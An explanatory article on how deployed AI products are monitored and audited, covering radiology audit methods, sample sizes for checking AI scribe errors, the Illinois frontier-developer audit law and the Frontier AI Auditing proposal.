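The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on monitoring AI products has four steps. First, the hospital lists its products and their versions, which UK law has required since October 2024 for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. Second, it decides what to monitor: whether staff use the product as intended, whether the product processes every relevant scan promptly, and whether its findings are correct. Third, it collects the data. Fourth, it acts on problems, which includes reporting harm or near misses to the regulator.

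Finding out whether a result was correct is the hard part of an audit. The guidance recommends comparing outputs with a reference standard "where possible", ideally laboratory tests on tissue or the patient's final outcome. But only patients with a suspicious finding have a biopsy, and outcomes can take years. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* describes a comparison of three lung nodule products on 152 patients, all with laboratory-confirmed nodules. In some small subgroups, 70% to 100% of the results that should have been positive were negative. This is a serious warning, but the sample can't show how the products perform for patients whose nodules weren't biopsied.

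The usual substitute is the radiologist's report. The guidance includes a sample audit of software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In the simple version, auditors review only the X-rays that the software flagged, which gives the positive predictive value but doesn't measure missed cases. In the fuller version, they also search the reports for collapsed lungs, and an expert settles any disagreement between software and report, but this still leaves out the cases that both missed.

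Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung. The radiologists find 90 and the software finds 80, with 78 found by both.

| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software found it | 78 | 2 |
| Software missed it | 12 | 8 |

The audit counts only 92 patients, so its estimate of the software's sensitivity is 80/92, or 87%, when the true figure is 80%. To correct this, someone would have to reread a random sample of the X-rays that both had called clear, and most of those would be normal.

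The hospital can run the first audit in "shadow mode", with the software's results hidden from clinicians. Once radiologists can see the results, their reports are no longer an independent check, and agreement may rise because they follow the software. According to the guidance, a hospital tracking change over time doesn't need to establish the truth in every case, as long as it uses the same method each time. For example, if disagreement between software and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% between audits, the hospital could review the affected cases and monitor the product more closely until it finds the cause.

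### How many outputs to check

The guidance leaves sample sizes to each hospital. Suppose 2% of an AI scribe's notes contained a serious error when a hospital approved it, and the hospital wants to know if the rate has risen to 4%. Staff check n randomly chosen notes against recordings and raise an alarm if they find too many errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the usual approximation is

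n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The exact requirement is slightly higher because errors come in whole numbers. The table gives exact results for some round numbers, with the alarm set to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm in each case.

| Notes checked | Expected errors at 2% | Expected errors at 4% | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting the rise |
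| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 55% |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 28 | 98% |

A hospital that checks 100 notes will probably miss a doubling of serious errors. Checking 500 takes about 42 hours at five minutes each, and a hospital can spare that time once or twice a year but probably not every month. Monthly checks would also have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Requiring a second sample of 500 to confirm each alarm cuts the false alarm rate per check to about 0.25%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real rise from 85% to 72%.

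The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original rate was 2%. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 900 notes from each period. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the hospital has to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, which takes about 790 notes instead of 390.

For software that looks for a disease, only patients who have the disease count towards the rate of missed cases. At the prevalence in the English study, an auditor using the 500-case rule would need about 51,000 visits to detect a rise in missed proliferative retinopathy from 2% to 4%. A programme with 20,000 visits a year would need two and a half years to reach that number.

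Hospitals could shorten this by pooling their results. The Royal College of Radiologists runs a registry of AI products that a hospital can use to find others with the same software, but it doesn't list error rates. A registry of results would have to keep each hospital's figures separate. If ten equally busy hospitals each had a 2% error rate and one hospital's rate doubled after it replaced its cameras, the pooled rate would rise only to 2.2%, which would be easy to miss.

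### Audits of general-purpose developers

SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

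The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on catastrophic risk, including its own published plan for managing that risk, so these audits won't measure everyday errors. Harm counts as catastrophic only if it passes the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage as in California and comes from a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. Even a translation error that seriously injured more than 50 people would normally fall outside that definition.

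AVERI's plans are broader. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026, arguing that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

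Brundage and colleagues list false medical information and buggy code among the failures that developers need to prevent, and their risk categories include harm to users from unreliable performance. But when they compared those categories with 300 recent AI incidents, they excluded incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. They also limit the audits to companies that develop the most capable models, which usually excludes companies that build a scribe on someone else's model, even though their choices of speech recognition, instructions and note format affect the error rate. An audit might verify a developer's claim about medical accuracy, but a hospital would still not know how often its scribe recorded the wrong drug.

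Brundage and colleagues recognise that high-risk uses need separate checks, but they start with developers because an improvement to one model benefits every product built on it. This reasoning is sensible for dangerous capabilities, which come mostly from the model, but less convincing for error rates, which depend heavily on where and how people use the product.

### Privacy, independence, leaks and updates

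Patients' records and police photographs are too sensitive to send to every vendor, so NIST and the English eye-screening team ran the vendors' software where the data was held. This also stops vendors from training on the test images. For products that run only on the vendor's servers, as many language models do, an auditor needs patients' consent, reliable removal of identifying details, or a contract that lets the vendor process the records but not keep them.

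Auditors who depend on developers for their income have a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, whose standards would need government approval. Some contributors to their proposal work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and UL Solutions, and so might gain from a rule requiring audits.

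Public funding avoids the problem of fees. NIST (2017) let developers enter a related face recognition contest free of charge. But relying on one agency means its interruptions affect everyone. NIST's tests stopped for just over a month in 2025 while it upgraded its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*.

Test data can leak without anyone copying them, because vendors can learn from each published score whether their last change helped. NIST's four-month limit slows this down. Hospitals planning repeated comparisons have an easier remedy. They produce new scans every day, so they can replace part of the test set each year. They should also keep some old cases to distinguish changes in the software from changes in the test's difficulty.

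Frequent updates are the hardest problem, because an audit can be out of date soon after publication. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the AI suddenly flagged nearly half of all mammograms, three times as many as before. A routine update to the mammography system had altered the contrast of the images, so the site had to set a new threshold even though the AI itself hadn't changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true, but this requires someone to notice the change.

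A hospital can catch many of these changes by running the old and new versions on the same scans. One hospital did this after an update to software that measures lung nodules, and the two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up care. This kind of check is quick and cheap because nobody has to establish the correct answers first. It doesn't show which version is right, but radiologists can use it to find the scans they need to read again.
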